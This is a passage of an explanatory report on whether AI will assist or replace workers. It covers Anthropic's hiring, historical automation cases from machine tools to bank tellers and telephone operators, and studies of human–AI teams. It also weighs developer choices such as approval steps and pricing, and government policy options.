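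Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "shortsighted" to give some software development to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University found that conditions in occupations exposed to AI had begun to worsen before ChatGPT's release. This finding is a reason not to attribute the national decline in junior hiring to AI based on Anthropic's experience, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's managers say they hired less.

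Anthropic has also moved people whose tasks AI took over. A product design team used to write short texts for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page. When AI began writing them in spring 2026, the team switched to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees who had been at the company for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. Anthropic has plenty of openings for people whose work has changed because it has just tripled in size. An insurer with a steady number of claims would have far fewer, even if it used the same agents and its managers wanted just as much to keep everyone.

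## Did technologies designed to help workers protect their jobs?

Employers usually decide what to do with saved labor only after a technology reaches them. Some engineers and trade unions have tried to influence the outcome earlier by designing tools that depend on workers' skills. Other inventions, including the cash machine, affected jobs in ways few people would have guessed from their purpose.

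### Engelbart's program

Engineers discussed augmentation long before AI companies did. Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute proposed a research program on it in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force. He treated a person and the tools, concepts and methods they use as a single system that research could improve. A later version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), defines augmentation as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it and to find solutions.

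Engelbart is best known for the computer mouse and for a 1968 demonstration of interactive computing that people now call the "Mother of All Demos". According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, his research aimed to help people deal with hard problems together, and technology was never its main focus.

Few tools designed for augmentation have spread as widely as the mouse. But Engelbart wanted to make people more capable, which doesn't necessarily keep them employed. An insurer may need fewer clerks when each one can handle more claims. The mouse is also too general to favor either outcome, since clerks can use it to settle claims and engineers can use it to write programs that settle claims without clerks. The effect on employment depended far more on what people built with these tools, and how much of it customers wanted, than on Engelbart's design.

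### Two ways to program a machine tool

Machine tools are a closer comparison to AI's deployment channels. In the 1940s and 1950s, engineers developed two ways to give instructions to the same kind of machine, and only one relied on the machine's operator.

A machine tool, such as a lathe or milling machine, cuts a piece of metal into a part. Traditionally, a skilled machinist guided the cutter with cranks and levers while watching and listening for trouble. Factories made many parts in small batches, so an automatic version had to be easy to reprogram. Engineers already knew how to make a machine follow electrical signals, so the hard part was getting the instructions onto a tape.

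General Electric (GE) demonstrated a system called record-playback in 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while the system recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape, so the machinist was in effect the programmer. The machine could then repeat the movements to within a thousandth of an inch.

Numerical control left the machinist out of the programming. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the Air Force in 1949, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the first machine three years later. A programmer in an office used the blueprint to describe the part mathematically, worked out the cutter's path and broke it down into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. In theory, the operator only had to load the metal, press a button and take out the finished part.

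Numerical control became the standard, and GE shelved record-playback. In *Social choice in machine design* (1979), the historian David Noble argued that managers and engineers preferred numerical control partly because it took control of production away from machinists. Machinists often held down their output to protect their piece rates or make the work last, and managers couldn't easily stop them because only the machinists knew how to run the machines.

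GE had particular reason to care about this because a strike had closed all its plants in 1946, and machinists led the union. GE's engineers began their automation project soon afterward and didn't tell the union about it. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published in 1984) quotes GE's Earl Troup as saying that with numerical control "there is a shift of control to management". An engineer from a machine tool company who saw record-playback said he wanted a machine that would "do what I say, not what I do".

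Noble takes that remark to mean both that managers, not machinists, should decide how the machine ran and that record-playback could only copy what a machinist could already do. He concedes that record-playback couldn't make the aircraft parts the Air Force wanted, which required the cutter to move along four or five axes at once. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, also attribute the original machines to a need for precision that even skilled operators couldn't readily achieve.

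Record-playback had other problems. It could copy errors from the pattern that guided the first cut, and its 200 or so electronic tubes worried manufacturers. GE's engineers thought they could fix many of the faults, but they had run out of money. The company also sold its controls only to machine tool builders, so small workshops, which might have found the system useful, probably never heard of it.

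Technical need is a good explanation for why the aircraft industry chose numerical control, but a poor one for why other metalworking firms did. Noble estimated that machinists could do more than 90% of metalworking jobs. For these other firms, the Air Force's money may have mattered more than precision or control over workers. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959 and paid to install more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories. Hamilton (1997) found that four British projects from the mid-1950s were all abandoned when the expected market failed to appear. British managers presumably also wanted control over their workshops, so that motive alone doesn't seem to have created much demand for the machines.

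Noble's interviews are good evidence of what some managers and engineers wanted, but weaker evidence that these wishes decided the outcome, because the Air Force's specifications and subsidies favored the same technology.

Record-playback was not a plan to save jobs either. One of its supporters at GE called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", because a factory could record their work and hire lower-paid operators for the rest of the work. In a shop with ten machinists, one might have made the recordings while less skilled people tended the other nine machines. That machinist would have kept his skill and gained influence, but his nine colleagues could have lost their jobs. Record-playback also remained in use for decades as a way to program industrial robots, which shows that a machine can depend on a worker's skill for its instructions and still take over the work.

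### What happened on the shop floor

Numerical control didn't remove the need for skilled operators as quickly as its supporters had hoped. Cutters wear down, castings vary and programs contain mistakes, so someone has to notice these problems and adjust the machine. Many manufacturers first assigned unskilled people to the new machines and soon had to reverse the decision. Operators also kept control of the pace. In some shops, Noble found the speed dials set uniformly at 70% or 80% of the programmed rate. Managers who locked the dials ran into problems because operators could no longer make the corrections needed to produce good parts.

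By the late 1970s, computers built into the machines let people edit programs on the shop floor, but factories differed in whom they allowed to do it. At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could change a program. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which made similar products on the same types of machines, operators routinely rewrote programs to make them safer or more efficient. The Norwegian metalworkers' union had hired its own computer researchers, and a union representative at the factory examined every new system before it was introduced.

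Bargaining power seems to have made the difference, because the machines were nearly the same. But these are two factories in two countries, and Noble describes Kongsberg as unusual even for Norway. The comparison also concerns who controlled the work, and doesn't show whether Kongsberg employed more machinists than it would have under American rules.

Noble's critics thought he generalized too much from aircraft manufacturing. In an exchange with the journalist James Fallows in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner, who ran a toolmaking company, wrote that large aerospace firms owned fewer than 10% of the machines. Most were in small workshops, where he thought they raised workers' skills. Fallows praised Noble's history but thought his claims about deskilling were overstated.

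These disputes are mostly about skill and authority, but Boustan and colleagues measured what happened to jobs. Japanese manufacturers developed cheaper, less precise machines for ordinary factories in the late 1960s, and computerized machine tools began to spread in the 1970s. The researchers recorded which kinds of machine tool each American metal industry used in 1958, before computerization, and tracked how quickly Japanese, German and Italian exports of each kind became computerized. An industry that relied on lathes, for example, was exposed to computerization earlier than one that relied on grinding machines, which were harder to automate.

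The table shows the differences associated with 10 percentage points more exposure, roughly the gap between the aircraft and motor industries in 1990. The percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates.

| Outcome in the industry | Difference |
|---|---|
| Value added per worker | +9% |
| All employees | −6% (not significant) |
| Production workers | −11% |
| College graduates | +19% |
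| Workers outside unions | −15% |
| Union members | no clear difference |

The losses of production jobs appeared in every version of the analysis, but the gain for college graduates disappeared when the researchers left out the precision instruments industry. This part of the study covered only seven industries, so a single industry can change a result.

In areas more exposed to the automation, fewer people worked in metal manufacturing by 2000, but more worked in other kinds of manufacturing, and total employment didn't fall measurably. Some metalworkers also went back to college. For decades the automation was limited to metal, so people could move to factories that worked with wood or plastic. Office workers may have fewer other jobs to move to if AI affects many kinds of office work at once.

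The result for union members is the best evidence in this history that bargaining power can protect jobs. Boustan and colleagues can't tell whether unions slowed the introduction of the machines or negotiated protection for workers after the machines arrived, but they suspect the latter. When General Motors modernized its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in the 1980s, for example, the union accepted the new machines and negotiated buyouts and job guarantees. Such guarantees protect people who already have jobs more than those who would have applied later.

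### Tools designed with workers

In the 1980s, two European groups went further than the Norwegian metalworkers and tried to design the technology itself.

In 1981, as newspapers were replacing manual layout and typesetting with computers, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union started a project called UTOPIA to steer the new tools toward protecting and improving skilled work, according to Bauhaus Dessau, a German design foundation. Typographers and researchers acted out future layout work with prototypes, some made of cardboard. This let the typographers say what they needed before anyone had written the software.

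*Co-operative Design*, a retrospective on the project, explains that the group wrote a specification for a text and image system that a Swedish manufacturer was developing. The group then studied a pilot of the image system in real production at the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*. The union sent the project's final newsletter to all of its roughly 50,000 members. *Scandinavian Design*, by Pelle Ehn, one of the researchers, describes workers' participation and skill as design goals in their own right, alongside productivity and quality.

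UTOPIA's method outlasted its product. In *Designing Democracy*, Lundin credits the project with founding a Scandinavian school of software development in which future users take part in the design. But a pilot at one newspaper couldn't protect typographers' jobs across the industry. The union had considerable influence over UTOPIA's design but very little over the technology that followed. Publishers could still buy other systems, and from 1985 desktop publishing software let people without a typographer's training lay out pages on an ordinary computer. Even if every newspaper had adopted a system like UTOPIA's, faster layout would have reduced the number of typographers unless newspapers printed many more pages.

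Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology, applied similar ideas to machine tools. He describes a tradition in which engineers use science to improve workers' practical knowledge and reject systems that would replace it. His colleague in this movement, Cooley, warned in *Human Centred Systems* (1987) that the deskilling of factory work was spreading to intellectual work, including engineering design.

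The European Commission funded a larger, similar project. CORDIS, its research database, describes the result as a network of personal computers that connected design, production planning and machining for companies making small and medium batches. The project answered the objection that human-centered machinery was impractical by installing the system in working factories and showing that machines could be programmed and scheduled this way alongside conventional equipment.

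The prototype came late, however. Boustan and colleagues report that 95% of Japan's lathe exports were already computerized by 1985, and those lathes had succeeded because they were cheap. A factory owner had little reason to buy a different system to preserve operators' skills unless it also made better parts or the workers could insist on it. The prototype was too small a project to measurably affect employment, so we can't tell from it whether human-centered machines would have kept more machinists in work.

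### Cash machines and bank tellers

Cash machines were designed to serve bank customers without a teller, rather than to help tellers do their work. Yet between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000 while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015).

An average urban branch needed about 21 tellers before ATMs spread and about 13 afterward, according to James Bessen, whose explanation appears in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Deregulation helped by removing limits on where banks could open branches. Tellers also became more useful for building relationships with customers (Conversable Economist, *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers*, 2015).

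The explanation is right but seems incomplete. If each branch needs 13 tellers instead of 21, banks must open 62% more branches to employ the same number. An essay quoted by the online commenter paxys puts the growth in urban branches between 1988 and 2004 at just over 40%, which would leave about 13% fewer urban tellers. The periods differ slightly and the staffing figures are averages, so this estimate is rough, but some of the growth in tellers probably came from elsewhere, such as smaller towns or the general expansion of banking.

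The number of tellers also grew by only about 5% in 17 years, much more slowly than total American employment, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce even in the period that people cite as a success.

In *Tellers, toil and technology* (2015), Bessen argued that new technology, including newer cash machines, was moving workers into new jobs instead of eliminating the need for them. The number of tellers has since fallen far below its peak. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but customers who bank by phone may not need a branch. If they don't, lower running costs can't create teller jobs as they did in the 1990s.

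Demand and deregulation protected tellers' jobs for a time, but later technology removed much of that protection. A study of tellers in 2002 would have reached a different conclusion from one done today.

### Spreadsheets: a tool for one worker replaces another

The electronic spreadsheet looked like a tool for assisting accountants. Dan Bricklin, one of its inventors, wanted a user to be able to change one number and watch all the others update. His idea became VisiCalc, a program that could do in seconds what might take a person a whole day. In a radio report published by WFAE (2015), the accountant Allen Sneider, who became its first registered owner, recalls that he was "flabbergasted" when he saw a prototype in a computer store.

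The people who had spent those days calculating were often bookkeepers and accounting clerks. According to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, citing the podcast *Planet Money*, the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 but 600,000 more accountants. Once recalculating a budget took almost no time, clients and managers began to ask what would happen if sales fell or a price went up. Answering these questions became a larger part of accountants' work.

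Spreadsheets weren't the only reason accounting gained 600,000 jobs. The economy also grew, and financial rules became more complicated. The net gain of 200,000 jobs also doesn't show who gained. A bookkeeper who lost her job at 50 couldn't easily become an accountant, because accounting jobs usually require a degree.

If researchers had kept usage records for the spreadsheet program VisiCalc like those for AI, most sessions would probably have looked collaborative, with an accountant typing in figures, looking at the result and trying again. The records would not have shown the clerks who no longer did the sums. The program's design affected which workers it assisted, but it did nothing to protect the clerks, and demand for analysis determined how many accountants the economy needed.

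### Telephone operators and the next generation

Telephone operators show why it matters whose jobs a study follows. In the early twentieth century, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women. Callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected the lines by hand. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T introduced mechanical switching in more than half of the American telephone network.

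AT&T's automation of its telephone switchboards eliminated most operators' jobs. Because AT&T converted cities at different times, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares what happened to young women in cities that had switched with what happened in those that hadn't yet. Automation did not reduce the overall employment of later generations of young women, because growth in office jobs and lower-skilled service work, including some new kinds of jobs, made up for the lost operator jobs.

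Women who were already operators did worse. A decade later, they were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. Individual women are normally difficult to follow from one census to the next because many changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees compiled by genealogists.

A count of operators would show neither finding, and a study of total female employment would miss the harm to the operators. Growing demand for other workers determined the outcome for the younger women. The machine's design affected them only by determining which jobs were lost.

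This is almost the reverse of the pattern in recent American payroll data on AI, where the youngest workers have fared worst. The difference may be due to how employers adjusted. When AT&T converted a city, it no longer needed most of its operators there, whereas an office that adopts AI can shrink gradually by hiring fewer beginners. The operators' history is therefore not a good reason to assume that today's young workers will easily find other jobs.

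The telephone case also shows that an employer can have a machine that does a task and still need the worker for years. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross investigate why AT&T took nearly a century to replace its operators. Connecting calls was a narrow task, but almost everything else the company did depended on how operators did it. AT&T had to reorganize itself and adapt the technology before automation could begin, and even then automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets.

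### Beyond the famous cases

These examples could support almost any rule if chosen selectively. Ending the history of bank tellers in 2002 would suggest that automation creates jobs, while counting only bookkeepers would suggest that helpful tools destroy them. Historians also tend to write about cases with surprising outcomes, so machines that replaced a few people as expected get less attention. Nobody can observe how failed designs such as record-playback would have affected jobs if they had spread.

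In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by studying inventions across the whole range of American occupations over eight decades. They looked for new work in the Census Bureau's index of job titles, which is updated as people report jobs not yet listed. In a draft, Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021) estimated that most Americans now work in kinds of jobs that appeared after 1940.

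Luohan Academy's *New Frontiers* explains how researchers separated automating inventions from augmenting ones by comparing the text of patents with two descriptions of each occupation. A patent counted as automation if it closely resembled the tasks that workers do, as listed in a dictionary of occupational tasks. To identify augmentation, the researchers looked for patents that resembled what an occupation produces, which they captured using the census index of occupations and industries. Such inventions could make the occupation's products or services more useful or varied.

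A patent for a device that reads claim forms would probably count as automation, because it resembles one of a claims clerk's tasks. A patent for a sensor that makes a new kind of insurance possible might count as augmentation for people who work in insurance, even though it doesn't help them with their existing tasks.

Occupations that receive many augmenting inventions tend to receive many automating ones too, but the effects differ. In *New Frontiers*, augmenting inventions increased demand for labor in an occupation and led to more new kinds of work, while automating inventions reduced demand and slowed the appearance of new work.

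This correlation could arise if inventors were attracted to growing occupations. Autor and colleagues therefore looked at breakthrough inventions that led to waves of patents two decades later, since an inventor in 1960 couldn't have been responding to a hiring boom in 1980. The results held, and the researchers conclude that the effects are causal. This is much stronger evidence than any single case, though it assumes that the earlier breakthroughs affected jobs only through the later patents they inspired.

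*New Frontiers* gives some support to the idea that the kind of technology matters, along with how much customers buy and how well workers bargain. But it defines "augmentation" differently from AI usage studies. A usage study would count a chat assistant that helps a clerk write letters as augmentation, but *New Frontiers* might well class it as automation, because the assistant's patent would probably resemble the clerk's existing task. We therefore can't apply the finding that augmenting inventions raise demand for labor to collaborative chat sessions. It applies better to AI that lets an occupation offer something new.

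In the first four decades after the Second World War, many of the new jobs appeared in middle-paid factory and office occupations. Since 1980, they have appeared mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

Automating inventions have also become more damaging to demand for workers over the last four decades, while augmenting inventions have not become more beneficial. If that continues, a mix of inventions that once kept demand steady would reduce it, and developers would have to shift further toward augmentation to keep it steady.

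## Could AI developers steer use toward assistance?

Any shift toward augmentation would depend partly on the companies that build AI models. Several of Anthropic's and OpenAI's choices could affect how much work an insurer or its clerks hand over to a model, although neither company decides how many clerks the insurer employs.

| What the developer chooses | Version that favors assistance | Version that favors delegation |
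|---|---|---|
| Default autonomy | The model suggests and the user acts | The model acts until it finishes or gets stuck |
| Approval steps | It asks before each action | It rarely asks |
| Style of help | It explains or asks questions | It delivers finished work |
| Pricing | A fee for each employee who uses it | A fee for each unit of work |
| Usage terms | A person must approve certain decisions | No such rule |
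| Benchmarks (standard tests of a model's ability) | Score of a person working with the model | Score of the model alone |

### Defaults, approvals and explanations

A University of Chicago study looked at Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Companies that used the agent by default merged 39% more pull requests (batches of code changes) than companies that didn't, according to LeadDev, a trade publication for software managers. But the study compared only 24 organizations with 8 others, and it's unclear how much of the gain came from the default and how much from having the agent at all. The increase in merged code also doesn't show whether the companies wanted more or fewer programmers.

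Users can change a default they dislike. Anthropic thinks use of automatic approval in Claude Code may have grown partly because users changed the setting as they got to know the product.

Users who keep the approval steps may not read the requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Programmers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than the rest, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents. The sample isn't representative, and the researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people finished the survey too quickly.

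Wu and colleagues also asked what would make programmers give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, programmers wanted agents with firm limits, visible actions or an easy way to undo mistakes. A developer that adds these controls to keep people in charge may therefore lead its users to delegate more.

*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of whether it matters if a model explains how to do a task or does it for the user. In the study, 131 adult learners did three programming tasks, each with a different AI tutor. One tutor built whatever the learner asked for, and another only asked questions. The third, an adaptive tutor, began with a question about each decision, then gave learners more help if they got stuck and less once they made progress.

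| Tutor | Sessions in which the learner asked it to build something | Sessions in which it gave away the full answer | Messages from the learner | Frustration (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds on request | 51% | about 3 in 5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Only asks questions | 24% | about 1 in 6 | 14.0 | 2.7 |
| Adaptive | 50% | about 1 in 16 | 16.8 | 2.4 |

The question-only tutor halved requests to build, but it frustrated learners the most. Learners asked the adaptive tutor to build as often as they asked the tutor that always complied, and it wrote more code for them, 25 lines per session compared with 15. But it first asked them about the decisions behind the code, and they reported putting in more effort.

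The same people used all three tutors, so this is good evidence that a design choice can change how much people delegate. It is weaker evidence about offices, because few employers would want a tool that takes three times as many messages to do a job, and workers might not put up with it either. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off an AI tutor's guardrails when given the option.

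### Prices, terms and benchmarks

Pricing affects the developer's own incentives. Suppose a developer charges an insurer $50 a month for each clerk who uses the model. If the insurer goes from 20 clerks to 17, the developer loses $150 a month. If the developer charges for each claim instead, it loses nothing when clerks leave and earns more as the model takes over more claims. Charging per employee therefore gives the developer a small incentive to want its customers to keep their staff. It has little effect on the insurer's staffing decisions, because $50 is small next to a clerk's wages. It may even encourage the insurer to delegate more to the model, since extra requests cost nothing under a flat fee.

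Nobody seems to have tested how much any of this matters. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little evidence even on how subscriptions and one-time fees affect the value people place on automating a task.

A developer's usage terms could, for example, require a person to approve every decision to refuse a claim. The developer would struggle to enforce this on an API customer because it can't see the customer's clerks at work. The rule would also do little to protect jobs, since one clerk can sign off the work that several used to do.

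Benchmarks affect what developers try to build. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that current benchmarks push the field toward replacement because they usually compare a model working alone with a person working alone. They want developers to also test people and models as teams, and to score what the people learn and how much control they keep, as well as the quality of the work.

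The obvious objection is that recruiting people for tests takes far longer than running a model through a list of questions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest quick tests of the model alone for every model, simulated users for improving the design, and real participants only when a system is close to release. They concede that simulated users probably show too little of real people's fatigue, emotions and biases.

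Some team benchmarks already exist. *CentaurEval* (2025) measures what people add to AI-assisted coding and includes a study with 45 participants. But it is also meant to help with "developing truly autonomous coding agents". Knowing where people still help is useful to a company that wants to do without them, so a team benchmark won't necessarily steer developers toward assistance.

### The Turing Trap

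The best-known explanation of why developers and firms favor replacement comes from Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal in 1950 to test whether a machine could imitate a person so well that nobody could tell their answers apart. The argument has five premises:

1. A machine that copies what people already do is a substitute for them. One that lets people do new things makes them more valuable.
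2. People whom a machine can replace lose bargaining power. What a clerk knows leaves the building with the clerk, but a company can own and copy the knowledge in a model.
3. Political power tends to follow economic power, so workers who have lost both can't make the owners share the gains later. This is the trap.
4. Augmentation would create more wealth than imitation.
5. Developers, firms and governments nevertheless have stronger incentives to imitate.

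Brynjolfsson supports the fourth premise by imagining an inventor who automated every job in ancient Greece, including herding sheep, making pots and bloodletting the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery but no modern medicine, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods rather than cheaper versions of old ones.

Incentives favor replacing workers. A researcher who copies a human ability knows in advance that the task is possible and useful. A manager can swap a machine into one step of a process without redesigning the rest, and can easily measure the result. Labor is the largest item in most budgets, and cutting costs is often easier than finding new customers. Investors also like businesses that can grow without hiring. Employers don't bear most of the harm that lost jobs do to families and towns, so the market won't correct the imbalance.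 Brynjolfsson adds that governments make it worse, mainly by taxing labor more heavily than capital.

The first premise is hard to apply. Brynjolfsson himself says in a footnote that the distinction between complements and substitutes can be "trickier in practice" than in theory. His example is jet engines, which made each pilot far more productive. The number of pilots grew because people flew much more, but if demand for flights had barely risen, the same engines would have put pilots out of work. As Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argued, a machine that copies an expert's skill can also open the expert's occupation to other people.

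The fourth premise has held up less well. New products need new workers only if machines can't make those products. In 2022 Brynjolfsson could cite his earlier research, which examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. AI agents now do much longer stretches of work, and an insurer could invent a new kind of policy and have them sell it and settle the claims.

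Firms' behavior only partly supports the fifth premise. In interviews, Anthropic's business customers described valuable uses of AI, most of which raised output and far fewer of which cut costs. Yet about two-thirds of those companies hired less because of AI, so a firm can avoid the narrow cost-cutting Brynjolfsson describes and still hire fewer workers.

His point about bargaining power is more convincing, because that power depends on how easily an employer could do without its workers, whatever the technology's designers intended.

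### What workers want

A developer that wanted to favor assistance would need to know which tasks workers want help with and which they would rather hand over. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks from O*NET. The workers first considered how much they enjoyed a task and whether they worried about losing their jobs, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do the task for them completely. Another group of 52 AI experts rated how well AI could do each task.

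Workers gave automation an average rating above 3, the middle of the scale, for 46% of tasks. The most common reason, given in 69% of the favorable or neutral responses, was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers in the arts, design and media favored automating only 17% of tasks.

Shao and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.17) between workers' desire to automate a task and AI's ability to do it. AI could do some tasks that workers didn't want automated, which the researchers call the "red light" zone, but couldn't yet do others that workers would gladly hand over. When the researchers matched startups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks, 41% of the matches involved tasks that workers were not keen to automate, which they describe as a mismatch. But the average number of startups per task didn't differ significantly between the zones, which suggests that the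 startups were ignoring workers' wishes more than working against them.

Shao and colleagues also used a five-point scale of human involvement, from AI doing the task alone to AI being unable to function without a person. Workers chose a higher level than the experts on 47.5% of tasks and the same level on 26.9%. The researchers interpret the workers' answers as the level of involvement they want. But the workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so the gap may partly reflect doubts about AI's abilities. Among the 28% of workers who expressed negative feelings about using AI, the most common concern was that it wasn't accurate or reliable enough, followed by fear of being replaced.

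Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults and found that people often wanted AI to do much of a task while they kept some involvement or the final say. Respondents were less willing to automate professional tasks than travel or communication. The scenarios were hypothetical, and each person judged only one work scenario. The survey was published in November 2026, but the answers date from early 2025, and workers who trust newer models more might answer differently.

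A developer could satisfy these wishes with an agent that does most of the work and waits for approval, but usage studies would probably count that as automation. Following workers' wishes also wouldn't necessarily protect employment. A claims clerk may be glad to stop checking forms for completeness, but the time saved could let the insurer leave a vacancy unfilled.

### What does the person add?

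Keeping a person involved requires wages and time, and it can also make the work worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

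In one of the experiments, the task was to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. People alone were right about 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer before making the final decision 69%. Compared with using the AI alone, an employer would pay for more labor and get 40 more mistakes per 1,000 reviews. When the task was to identify birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

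Vaccaro and colleagues found across the experiments that when the person was better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either one alone. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find and analyze new studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers on generative AI. The table gives average differences in standard deviations, so 0.5 means half the typical spread between individual results.

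| Comparison | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second row is less certain in the new analysis, because only 171 of its 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably tested models now out of date. If newer models outperform people on more tasks, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews.

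Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this. In a claims office, the model might check the forms while clerks decide on coverage, instead of both working on every step. Form checking would then be fully automated, so the best way to combine people and AI may involve automating some of the people's tasks.

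Employers may keep a person involved for reasons other than accuracy, such as a legal requirement or an insurer that wants somebody to look for rare but expensive mistakes. That person has to be able to catch the mistakes. In the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), AI improves a worker's results only if the worker can check its output reliably, and workers who can't may still find it worthwhile to delegate. Developers could help by making errors easier to spot. But checking limits how much an employer gains from an agent, which gives employers a strong incentive to drop the check once they trust the model. *Writing vs shipping code* describes this limit for code that people must review before a company can use it, and human attention is already the bottleneck at Anthropic.

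### Customers, rivals and upgrades

AI developers have the most control over their own apps. API customers design their own products and decide whether anyone reads the results. OpenHands, the agent in the student experiment with GitHub Copilot, ran on Anthropic's model, but Anthropic didn't build the agent. If Anthropic stopped selling agents, its API customers could still make their own. Anthropic could try to block those agents, but a request to label one claim form looks much the same whether or not a clerk will see the answer.

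A developer that restricted such uses would lose customers to its rivals. If 80 of 100 insurers that wanted to automate switched suppliers, the restriction could change delegation at the other 20 at most. Some of those 20 might still cut jobs after giving their clerks a fast chat assistant.

Open-weight models weaken a developer's control further. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. A company can then remove the approval steps, and the developer can't see how the company uses the model or change its settings later. Even a model that isn't the best available can take work from people if it is good enough at the task, and checking forms is an easy task.

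A product that starts as an assistant may not remain one. If claims handlers rarely correct their copilot, the insurer might let a newer version settle simple claims by itself. The developer's original design would then have delayed delegation without preventing it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say and what they ship

Anthropic says it aims to influence what businesses do with the labor they save. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that businesses can often use AI either for "cost savings", by getting the same work from fewer staff, or for "innovation", by getting more work from the staff they have. He thought there "may be some room to steer companies towards innovation" and wrote that Anthropic was "actively thinking about this", but he added that any competitive AI company would have to serve some of both. He described all his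 proposals, including taxes, as ways to buy time, because he expects AI will eventually be able to do everything.

Steering customers toward innovation is a different goal from steering them toward assistance. An insurer could use agents to handle more claims with the same 20 clerks, which Amodei would call innovation. It could also give every clerk a chat assistant, handle the same number of claims and cut four jobs.

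Amodei didn't name a price, default setting or contract term that would favor innovation. In May he repeated the distinction and said that doing more with the same resources "requires creativity". Fortune (2026) reported the remark and suggested that his more optimistic tone might reflect new evidence or the political damage from his earlier warnings about job losses.

Anthropic has made its coding agent more independent. In August, it made an automated check the usual default in Claude Code. That was not a move toward assistance, although it may not have changed who was in charge.

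OpenAI encourages its business customers to delegate work to AI agents. Its *From assistance to execution* (2026) advises managers to extend the use of agents beyond engineering and to turn individual employees' successes into standard practice. For example, a worker who used to ask AI how to prepare a presentation can now have an agent gather the information and draft the slides. OpenAI also recommends clear permissions and human review. These safeguards could keep people involved in decisions, but they are not a commitment about jobs. OpenAI reports that engineers at Virgin Atlantic now rework old code in 30 minutes instead of two weeks, but it doesn't report what they do with the time they save.

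Both companies have also released learning modes, which guide users toward an answer instead of supplying it. Of the product changes described here, these come closest to assistance. However, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found in a literature search no public evaluation, as of mid-2026, of whether any learning mode in use improves learning. Even evidence that one does would not show whether employers whose junior staff used it would hire more junior staff.

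## Could governments steer use toward assistance?

A developer that restricts delegation may lose customers to its rivals, but a government can tax or regulate every supplier in its market. Most proposals for government action work through taxes, public spending or workers' bargaining power. They are usually meant to raise demand for labor, and few depend on whether a model is deployed through chat, an API or an agent.

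### The economic case for steering

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask which technologies a government should encourage if it cares how income is distributed. If the government could move money between people at no cost, it should let firms choose whichever technologies produce the most and then share out the proceeds.

Suppose one kind of AI would give an economy $110 million a year, with $50 million going to workers and $60 million to owners. Another would give it only $105 million, but workers would get $60 million and owners $45 million. If the government can transfer money between the groups at no cost, it should prefer the first kind, because it can move $12 million from owners to workers and leave both better off than under the second.

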